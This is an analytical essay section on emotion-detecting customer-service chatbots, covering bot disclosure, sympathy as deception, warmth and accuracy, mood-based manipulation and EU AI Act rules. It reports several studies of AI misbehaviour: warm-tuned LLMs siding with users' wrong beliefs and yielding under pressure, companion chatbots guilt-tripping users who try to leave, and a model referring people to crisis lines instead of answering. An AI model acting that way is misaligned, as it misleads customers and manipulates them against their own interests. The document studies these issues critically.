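Nothing in the sample reply identifies the sender, and its "I" could refer to a person or a program. Some developers have treated this confusion as a sign of success. Song and colleagues write that humanlike service "may even convince customers" that Alibaba's chatbots "are indeed individuals", and that emotion analysis plays a vital role in making them humanlike. They give no evidence that customers were convinced. Many AliMe users evidently knew they were talking to a program, since the service experts had to prepare a reply for people who complained that the chatbot was bad.

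If customers buy less when they know they are talking to a chatbot, a company has a financial reason not to tell them. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, tested this by randomly assigning more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Some of those called by a chatbot learned this at the start of the call, some learned it later and some never did.

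The undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a machine cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Later disclosure reduced the loss, as did customers' prior experience with AI. Luo and colleagues recommend late disclosure to limit the damage, but this helps the company more than the customer, who may have decided to buy by the time they find out.

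These were unexpected voice calls to people who could simply hang up. A customer with a missing refund has started the chat and needs something from it, so disclosure probably does a company much less harm there. A later experiment did find a smaller effect when the calls were part of people's work. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%.

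The evidence on text chats is weaker because it comes from a survey. In *Exploring consumers' response to text-based chatbots in e-commerce*, Cheng, Bao and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 299 consumers. People who found a chatbot empathetic or friendly also trusted it more. The researchers expected disclosing that the chatbot was a machine to strengthen both links, because customers would value good manners more in a machine. Disclosure strengthened the link between friendliness and trust but weakened the link between empathy and trust. Friendliness was also less strongly linked to trust when the task was complex.

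The survey can't show what caused what, but the result is plausible. Customers can appreciate a pleasant program, but "I understand how frustrating this is" becomes less convincing once they know a program wrote it. If so, a company that discloses its chatbot loses little by making it friendly without having it claim to understand anyone's feelings. Disclosure can also help with angry customers. In *Blame the Bot*, a warning that the agent was "just a bot" kept a humanlike chatbot from raising expectations. Some places require disclosure by law.

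### Believing that the chatbot feels sorry

A customer who knows that a chatbot is replying may still react as if it cared. Researchers can measure how much it matters who people think wrote a reply by showing them the same text labelled with different senders.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a first study in which about 1,050 people rated advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or both. They rated the advice as more empathetic when the label named a human than when it named an AI. The difference was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. A randomly chosen rating of "human" advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of "AI" advice about 58% of the time. Advice credited to both was rated no more empathetic than advice credited to an AI alone. A company that describes its replies as "written by AI and checked by our team"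 might therefore get little credit for the checking.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak's 2024 study, in which an AI label made people feel less heard, also compared AI replies with human ones. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people generally rated the AI's replies as more supportive. With accurate labels, this advantage and the negative effect of the AI label cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by a human and an AI.

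The experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* let people choose between a response from a human and one from an AI. They preferred the human, even though they found the AI's responses more empathetic and those responses made them feel more heard. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), two of the researchers, Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger, call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The AI's responses were usually rated higher than even those written by trained crisis responders. Frequent AI users were no more inclined to choose the AI, though a minority did prefer it.

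One possible explanation is effort, since a person who writes a kind message spends time and attention on someone in a way that an AI cannot. But participants thought the AI had put more effort into its responses. Wenger admits that this is hard to interpret, because people may have answered as if the AI were human. Responses that seemed to take more effort were also rated as more empathic, and this link was stronger for human writers than for AI.

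These studies are about emotional support, so they only partly apply to refunds. Someone who wants comfort after a bereavement has good reason to care who offers it, but many customers want their money back more than they want sympathy. Wenger also suggests that AI empathy may be most useful when no human is available, as is often the case when a customer writes in the middle of the night.

### Whether "I'm sorry for the delay" is just a convention

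Many companies would defend the sample reply by pointing out that nobody takes a service apology literally. Customers know that a member of staff who types "I'm sorry for the delay" fifty times a day isn't sad each time. The phrase acknowledges a problem and keeps the conversation civil, and it works equally well when software sends it.

Philosophers have developed versions of this defence. Danaher describes Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell's argument that every conversation has its own norms and that being polite sometimes matters more than being fully candid. On this account, an apology that stays within those norms doesn't deceive. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel go further, arguing that emotional signals help people and robots to coordinate, and that people react to them immediately, without first forming a belief about what the robot feels. On their view, people aren't deceived because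 they hold no false belief. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that speaking machines create to stage magic, whose audience knows that it is watching a trick.

Danaher has a different reason for thinking such signals seldom deceive. We can't observe anyone's feelings directly, so we judge other people by their behaviour, and he argues that we should judge robots the same way. If a robot behaves consistently and in every respect as if it cared, people are entitled to treat its care as genuine. AliMe would fail this test. It picks a prepared apology when its classifier is confident enough, but does little else that a sorry person would do, such as checking the next day whether the money arrived. Danaher would call its sorrow incomplete rather than fake, but the customer still has no good reason to believe in it.

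The label experiments are the main answer to the convention defence, because they contradict its central claim that people treat sympathy as a mere formula. If people did, it wouldn't matter who sent it. The Penn State team describes a further experiment in which everyone received AI-written responses with random labels. People found the responses labelled as human more empathetic, and the more they suspected that an AI had edited a "human" response, the less empathetic they found it.

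This answer is good but not conclusive, because people may think less of anything an AI writes, rather than react to the absence of a feeling they had assumed was there. In the medical study, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as it lowered ratings of empathy.

Critics can also use Damiano and Dumouchel's argument against them. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, whom Danaher also discusses, worry about humanlike signals because people react to them automatically. A customer who has formed no belief about the chatbot's feelings has no false belief to correct, but may still become more trusting or less willing to complain. Sherry Turkle objects more fundamentally that simulated feeling is never feeling, and that such signals make people think the relationship is mutual. Her objection is much stronger for a companion chatbot that tells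 a lonely user it missed them than for a service chatbot that apologizes once about a parcel.

The defence that sympathetic phrases are only conventions also works better for some phrases than for others. "I'm sorry for the delay" is a convention, but "I understand how frustrating this is" implies that the chatbot knows how the customer feels, when it has only a classifier's guess. "It breaks my heart to read this" goes well beyond what customers expect from staff. A company can avoid most of the problem by writing "We're sorry your refund is late", because the company can apologise whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

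### Believing that the company will act

An apology from a company usually implies that it accepts there is a problem and will try to fix it. In the sample reply, "we're looking into it" makes this explicit. That statement is false if the chatbot has only chosen a soothing sentence, without opening a case or alerting a member of staff.

Believing that the company is dealing with the refund can harm the customer more than the first two beliefs. The customer will probably stop chasing the refund and may miss a deadline for disputing the payment with their bank, whereas someone who wrongly thinks the chatbot is sorry may lose nothing.

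Two other replies to the same complaint differ in whether they offer a remedy. The first is "I'm so sorry, I can imagine how upsetting this must be. Thank you for your patience." It says nothing false about the refund, but it offers sympathy in place of a remedy, and the customer might not notice until the next day that it promised nothing. The second is "I'm sorry this is 18 days late. I've asked the payments team to send it again, and you'll get an email by 5 p.m. tomorrow." This reply includes both sympathy and a remedy, and the customer can check the next day whether the promise was kept.

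Isaac and Bridewell's account also covers the first reply. They count paltering (distracting someone with an irrelevant truth) as deception if it serves a hidden purpose. Sympathy would meet that definition if a company used it to end chats it didn't intend to resolve. An outsider can't easily tell this from bad chatbot design, since both produce the same words.

The gap can arise without bad intent, as AliMe's design shows. When AliMe responded only to a customer's emotion, its reply couldn't refer to the customer's problem, let alone fix it. Taobao's newer AI system could carry out tasks, but in the case of the refund that left out a service fee, it too apologised without finding the mistake.

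LLMs can also offer sympathy instead of an answer. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added sentences to questions from standard tests to make the writer seem sad, angry, happy or desperate. On one set of medical questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred the writer to crisis support instead of answering the question. If a customer said they were desperate for their refund, a service chatbot that responded the same way might refer them to a helpline and never look up the payment.

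A company can prevent false promises fairly easily, because it can check them against its system records without knowing what the customer felt. It can let the chatbot write "we're looking into it" only after the software has created a case, and include the case number in the reply. It can also search old chats for such promises and count how many have no matching case.

### Believing that the facts are right

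The last sentence of the sample reply is what the customer hoped to hear. If the company doesn't refund delivery fees, the reply's warmth may make the mistake harder to notice. In the small study by Brun and colleagues, people thought a chatbot that adapted to their emotions was more knowledgeable, although it solved no more problems. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the United States used a simulated LLM that called itself either "I" or "the system". They rated the information from the "I" version as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested.

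Warm replies may also contain more mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute with five general-purpose models. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained each model further on the rewritten conversations and compared it with its original version.

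The researchers asked both versions questions with clear answers, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models got more wrong on all four tasks, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine).

In further tests, the researchers added a sentence about the user's mood, a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London") or both. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

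| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and probably describes particular models under the worst conditions.

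Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell people what they want to hear. The customer who assumed the delivery fee was refundable belongs in the wrong-belief row. For service chatbots, the wrong-belief result probably matters more than the result for sadness, because upset customers are more often angry or annoyed than sad. Anger made no significant difference to the gap, so a warm model would make about as many extra errors with an angry customer as with a calm one.

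None of the tests involved customer service. A service chatbot can avoid much of the problem by not relying on the model's memory. If the chatbot copies the delivery rules from the company's database, training for warmth can't change them. AliMe's comforting replies avoided this risk because experts wrote them in advance. The risk is greatest when an LLM writes the whole answer, including the facts.

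### Whether warmth causes the errors

Training a model further can make it worse at other tasks, whatever the new data contains. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter on average, but this accounted for little of the gap.

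The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had reported nearly the same average effects. For publication, the team added GPT-4o to the cold-training test and changed "makes" in the title to "can". They also compared the result for sadness with a slightly different baseline, which changed the reported increase in the gap from nearly 100% to 60%.

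Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on several versions of them, including one with the replies unchanged. If warmth were the cause, the models trained on unchanged replies should have kept their accuracy. The table averages scores on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medical exam questions, which both teams tested.

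| Model | Original | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Most of the loss appeared without added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

Both teams could be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may lose other abilities more easily. The models that passed the cold-training test were much larger, and for them warmth remains the best explanation of the extra errors.

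Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth can make a model less honest. In a second experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples that more closely matched the subjects covered by the tests. One version was warm throughout. The other, which they call adaptive, was direct for mathematics and law, professional for medicine, firm when a user pressed a mistaken view, and warm for emotional support. Accuracy mostly held up in both versions. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true, the warm version scored lower for honesty than the adaptive one in all three models, with 27% against 42% for Llama, 22% against 51% for Qwen and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek.

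### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

Most companies that buy an LLM will set its tone with a system prompt (written instructions) rather than train it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in the prompt also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than training did. The drop was up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

More specific instructions can help. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. It did best when they asked for warmth about emotional content and directness about facts. But no prompt they tried stopped the model from siding with users. Even with the best prompt, it gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a test designed to provoke sycophancy.

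Newer models respond better to such instructions, though they may become cold. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages and often pressed for a particular answer. An LLM judge gave separate scores for sycophancy, such as giving in to insistence without new evidence, and for failing to acknowledge or distorting what the user had shared. This separation matters because some earlier tests counted any acknowledgment of feelings as a step towards sycophancy.

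With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations, but seven of the eight were rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made all eight colder. The researchers then wrote a balanced prompt instructing the model to hold its position under pressure, recognise what the user had disclosed and keep its warmth in proportion. The table shows the results for two of the four models they tested it on.

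| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The balanced prompt removed most, but not all, of the conflict, since the accuracy-first prompt still produced the least sycophancy. The balanced prompt's results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned it by hand to score well under their own rules. They tested everyday topics such as work, health and family, so a company would have to repeat the exercise with its own policies.

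Such a test should include customers who ask more than once. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. A chatbot may correctly tell the customer that delivery fees aren't refundable, then give in when they write, "But I've been waiting 18 days, surely you can make an exception."

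## How detected emotion can be used against the customer

A company can use a customer's mood against them without saying anything false. Its chatbot might offer a voucher only to people who sound angry, or suggest travel insurance to someone who has just said they are worried about a flight. The usual objection is that this manipulates the customer, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

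### Two accounts of manipulation

In their influential account of manipulation, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide (*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*). In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they distinguish it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative.

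In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that manipulation is sometimes open. A relative who sighs "I suppose I'll spend Christmas alone" hides nothing, yet many people would call the remark manipulative. Klenk considers influence manipulative when the person exerting it doesn't care whether it shows the other person a reason to act. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

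Klenk's account covers more cases, perhaps too many. It would seem to count a shop's pleasant music as manipulation, because shops play it without meaning to give anyone a reason to buy. Under the hidden-influence account, it's unclear how much a company must reveal. A customer who reads about "personalising your experience" in a privacy policy will hardly know why a particular offer appeared after a particular message.

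### Four ways to use a customer's mood

| Use | What the system must know | What it changes | Who gains | Documented or possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm apology to an angry customer | The customer sounds angry | The tone of the reply | Often both sides | Documented at Alibaba |
| Discount only for angry customers | The customer sounds angry, and what the company can offer | The price | Angry customers, and the company if this costs less than a general offer | Possible with existing software |
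| Sales offer timed to relief or anxiety | The emotion and when it appears | Which offer appears, and when | The company, and sometimes the customer | Possible; Meta and OpenAI already choose ads using chats |
| Guilt-laden reply to a cancellation | The customer wants to leave | How unpleasant leaving feels | The company | Documented in companion apps when users say goodbye |

The apology is the easiest of these uses to defend. AliMe's customers may not have known that software had scored their mood, but a calmer tone doesn't usually exploit a weakness in how people make decisions. It could if the company used sympathy to stop people chasing their refunds. On Klenk's account, whether the apology is manipulative depends on why the company chose the words. An apology that explains the delay gives the customer a reason to wait, but one chosen only because it raises ratings does not.

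Giving angry customers a discount is harder to classify. Suppose two customers' parcels are equally late, but only the angry customer gets $10 off. The polite customer has lost money, but nobody has influenced their decisions, so neither account clearly treats them as manipulated. The better objection is that the company treated them unfairly. The angry customer might be manipulated if the $10 persuades them to drop a claim worth $50. Such a discount would be easy to automate, since Zendesk already adds sentiment tags that can trigger automatic actions.

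Timing an offer to a customer's anxiety is the clearest case of hidden influence. If a company shows insurance to worried travellers because worried people overestimate risks, it is exploiting a weakness they don't know it has detected. The same offer could be reasonable if the policy covers exactly what the traveller fears and the chatbot explains the price and the exclusions. A company can use relief in a similar way, for example by having its chatbot offer a paid membership just after a customer learns that their refund has arrived. A company can test such an offer by asking whether it would be willing to add "We're showing you this because you sound worried."

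In an older case, journalists cited in *Online Manipulation* reported that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering tools that target people by emotional state.

The two accounts differ most over cancellations. Suppose a customer asks to end a subscription and the chatbot replies, "After all this time, you're just leaving us?" The customer can see the attempt to make them feel guilty, so it isn't obviously hidden. On Klenk's account it is still manipulative, because guilt towards a chatbot is no reason to keep paying for something. The company can send this reply without detecting any emotion, as long as it recognises that the customer wants to leave. An emotion label could help it choose between making the customer feel guilty and offering a discount.

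### What companion chatbots do when users say goodbye

The closest experimental evidence on cancellations comes from companion chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by measuring how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three datasets, people did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

The team then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". For each app, two of the researchers judged whether the replies to 200 farewells were emotionally manipulative. The manipulative share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. It was zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

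The headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", which is misleading because they came from simulated users of real apps. The companies may not have written or wanted these replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training.

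They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment. In it, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

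| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraining the user, as in "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
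| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Appearing needy, as in "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye. That is between three and four extra messages and less than a minute and a half. Some of the effect comes from the wording, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply.

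Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger partly explained the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, people said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. After the chatbot "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight that evening.

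The needy, guilt-inducing reply held people for about 42 seconds but raised their intention to stop using the app by 24 points. The hint did not raise it. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation that uses the fear of missing out. His own data partly contradict this, because people rated the hint as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They may have noticed the tactic but not minded it much.

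### Would this work in a cancellation chat?

Some of this effect would probably carry over to customer service. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at something the user hadn't seen worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship. Customers can be curious too, and a chatbot could easily reply, "Before you cancel, there's an offer on your account you haven't seen." The company also has a stronger motive to try this with a cancellation than with a refund, because it loses income when a subscription ends.

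But De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed in a chat and how many messages and words they wrote, which is very different from measuring whether they kept paying for a service. Nobody in their experiments had a subscription to cancel. A customer who has decided to save $15 a month may read the offer and still cancel. Guilt seems especially unlikely to work for a phone company, because few customers believe its chatbot would be sad if they left.

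Participants could also leave by pressing a clearly visible button. If customers can cancel only through the chatbot, it can delay them by repeatedly asking questions, regardless of how they feel. The extra messages might then be due more to obstruction than to emotional influence.

A proper test would give different replies to customers who ask to cancel, then count completed cancellations, later complaints and requests for refunds of the extra months. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a partial model for this, a test environment that places scripted manipulation in live AI conversations and links each attempt to a decision the user makes. An experiment with 150 people used it to compare ways of warning users.

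### When anger pays

Taobao's software already sends customers who show frustration to a member of staff. A polite customer with the same problem may stay with the chatbot, and can lose money if only a person finds the mistake, as with the missing service fee.

How much anger pays depends on the detector as well as on the staff. Suppose customers are each owed $20 because of the same mistake. Staff find the mistake 60% of the time and the chatbot finds it 20% of the time. The detector flags 70% of angry customers and 2% of polite ones, and every flagged chat goes to staff. Angry customers then get their money 48% of the time and polite customers 21%. The average gain from writing angrily is

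gain = (recall − false alarm rate) × (staff success − chatbot success) × amount owed

or (0.70 − 0.02) × (0.60 − 0.20) × $20, which is $5.44. A more accurate detector would increase the reward for anger. A chatbot that was as good as staff at finding mistakes would remove it.

Customers could learn to show anger without knowing this formula. Someone who gets a refund only after typing in capitals may start the next chat in capitals, and advice to do so spreads easily online. Yom-Tov and colleagues noted that some customers already use anger this way with human staff. If many calm customers feigned anger, the label would become less useful for finding people who are really upset.

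The Taobao experiment didn't measure either effect, because it didn't compare polite and angry versions of the same complaint or track whether a handover made a customer's next message angrier. Repeat contacts also rose after emotional handovers, which suggests that angry customers may reach a human agent without getting their problem solved.

A company could measure the unfairness by writing 500 pairs of test complaints that differ only in tone and comparing the outcomes. To find out whether customers learn to act angry, it could transfer a random group of frustrated customers to a human agent early, then compare the tone of their first message in the next chat with that of similar customers who weren't transferred early.

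The company can also avoid much of the problem by basing rewards on facts. A rule that gives $10 to everyone whose parcel is a week late treats polite and angry customers alike. So does a rule that passes a chat to staff after two failed answers, and neither rule depends on a detector that may misread someone's dialect. The company could still use the anger label to choose a gentler tone.

### Advertising based on chats

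Meta and OpenAI use chats with their general-purpose assistants to choose ads. These assistants aren't service chatbots, but the rules for them show how companies decide which personal disclosures to keep from advertisers. The table describes those rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Facebook and Instagram | Below answers on the Free and Go plans |
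| What the company uses | Typed and spoken chats | The current chat, plus past chats and memory if personalisation is on |
| Sensitive subjects it excludes | Religious and philosophical beliefs, politics, health, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, union membership | Among others, politics, personal health, mental distress, grief, loneliness, emotional dependence and serious financial hardship |
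| What users can switch off | No switch for the use of chats | Personalisation; users can also remove ads by paying more or accepting tighter limits |
| Regional exceptions | Not in the EU, the UK or South Korea | No personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland |

Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's chats with Meta AI for advertising from 16 December 2025, and gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026) reports that a working group at Japan's communications ministry has since confirmed that Meta uses adults' chats this way. The working group also found that LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE, shows ads that match what people ask its AI and offers no way to opt out. Google and TikTok told the group that they don't use chats to target ads.

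Companies can also use data from outside a chatbot to shape its replies. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, reports that Meta planned to use people's activity with other businesses to personalise its AI's replies, starting in July. People can turn off this personalisation, but that doesn't stop Meta from collecting the data.

Meta's list of excluded topics doesn't mention emotion. The health exclusion should cover someone who tells Meta AI about depression, but probably not someone who is nervous about a first date or relieved to have found a new job. Meta doesn't say that it infers moods from chats, but its published limits wouldn't prevent it from using moods it inferred.

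OpenAI's limits on ads have changed more. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had expanded them to 89 countries by late October, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026). At launch, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* not to show ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or ...". The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) had already criticised this commitment as vague and easy to reinterpret. OpenAI then changed the rules four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

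The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) is much more specific about emotion. It rules out ads in conversations that show either unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or a real person's emotional vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness or relationship distress, but a passing reference to emotion doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation. "I can't sleep because I'm about to lose the house" should rule out ads, but "I'm a bit stressed about Friday's flight" may not, and a travel company might pay well to appear below that message.

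OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the context and intent of a conversation, but not mood, among the signals that determine which ad appears. But the software doesn't need to label an emotion to respond to it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the system searches for ads using embeddings of the conversation, and that a language model interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. A traveller's worry could therefore affect the choice of ad even if nobody designed the system to target worried people.

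OpenAI also has to detect when users are vulnerable in order to keep ads away from them. The same kind of inference that could help sell insurance to an anxious person can therefore protect that person, but if the software misses their fear or grief, the ad appears. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see chats and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, though Zoltan points out that outsiders can't verify the claim about answers.

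Zoltan also lists sponsored products and prompts in Amazon's shopping chats, which are closer to customer service. A retailer's assistant can handle a complaint and sell a replacement, so the company can profit from the customer's mood without an outside advertiser.

### Staff have always read customers' moods

Defenders of these systems can reasonably reply that none of this is new. A good shop assistant speaks gently to an angry customer, and a manager may offer a discount to end a scene. Salespeople have long known that relief puts customers in a mood to buy. If we accept this from people, it seems odd to object when software does the same, often less skilfully.

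This is a good defence of the calm apology, but a weaker defence of offers and retention. A pushy salesperson affects only the customers they meet, whereas a company can apply one instruction to every chat at once. A customer who gets an unhelpful employee can also try another, but every copy of a chatbot follows the same rule.

Software can also keep a record of a customer's emotions. Zoltan compares an ad based on the current chat to a shop assistant who hears a question and points to a shelf, but adds that the assistant forgets the customer afterwards. A company could store "gets anxious about money" beside someone's name and use it a year later. Opting out of targeted ads wouldn't necessarily erase such a note. All four companies in the Japanese review said they don't automatically delete the information of people who opt out, and may use it for other purposes.

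The biggest difference between a chatbot and a salesperson is how much a company can test. De Freitas and colleagues tested each reply on about 200 people and found that a hint produced almost four times as many messages as neediness. A company with a million chats a month could run such tests separately on angry, anxious and grateful customers, and keep the reply that sold the most to each group. A salesperson also learns from experience, but much more slowly and from far fewer comparisons.

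A company could manipulate customers without anyone there intending to. Klenk warns in *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* that generative AI increases the risk of unwitting manipulation. If software keeps using a reply because it reduces cancellations, regardless of whether it gives customers a good reason to stay, that is very close to what Klenk means by indifference.

Records and tests can also protect customers, because they make the company's behaviour easier to check. Few shops could show how their staff treated nervous customers last year. A company with a chatbot can search its logs for offers made after a customer was labelled anxious, and count how many of those customers cancelled or asked for a refund within a month. If the rate was much higher than among calm customers who bought the same product, the company would have good reason to stop timing the offer for when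 customers seem anxious.

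## Which laws apply to emotion inferred from chat text

The EU's AI Act applies much stricter rules to inferring emotion from keystroke timing than from the words typed. Suppose the customer with the missing refund lives in the EU, and the company runs two programs to estimate whether they are angry. One classifies their words and returns a probability of 0.58 for anger. The other times their keystrokes, because people may type differently when they are upset.

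### Words and keystrokes in one chat window

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data about a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. Its strictest rule on the subject bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Five paragraphs of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) help to classify the two programs.

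| Paragraph | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| 245 | The ban covers only inferences from biometric data |
| 251 | Inferring emotion from written text is outside the ban; inferring it from the way someone types is inside |
| 254 | A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't stop it tracking customers' |
| 265 | Inferring emotion or sentiment from anything other than biometric data is out of scope |
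| 266 | The ban doesn't cover systems aimed at customers, even if they use keystrokes, but biometric ones are high-risk |

Neither program breaks the ban, because the ban protects workers and students rather than customers. But the keystroke program is still an emotion recognition system, so the company has to tell customers that the program is running, and will later have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Neither duty applies to the program that classifies words.

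If the company fed both kinds of data into one model, the definition would probably cover the whole model. It is less clear whether the timing of whole messages, such as a ten-minute silence before "fine, thanks", is biometric data in the way that typing rhythm is, since a chat service records when each message arrives anyway.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition exclude customers' text more clearly than staff's. For customers, the exclusion follows from the Act's definition, which is limited to biometric data. The workplace ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads that limit into it for consistency with the rest of the Act. Its guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. The legal position in Europe would therefore be less certain for software like Alibaba's, which flags staff messages that show a poor attitude, than for software that labels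 customers' messages.

The same distinction applies to phone calls and chats. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a call-centre system that analyses tone, pitch and volume to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human agent, and class it as high-risk. Taobao's monitor makes a similar decision, but it wouldn't count as emotion recognition under the Act if it worked only from typed words.

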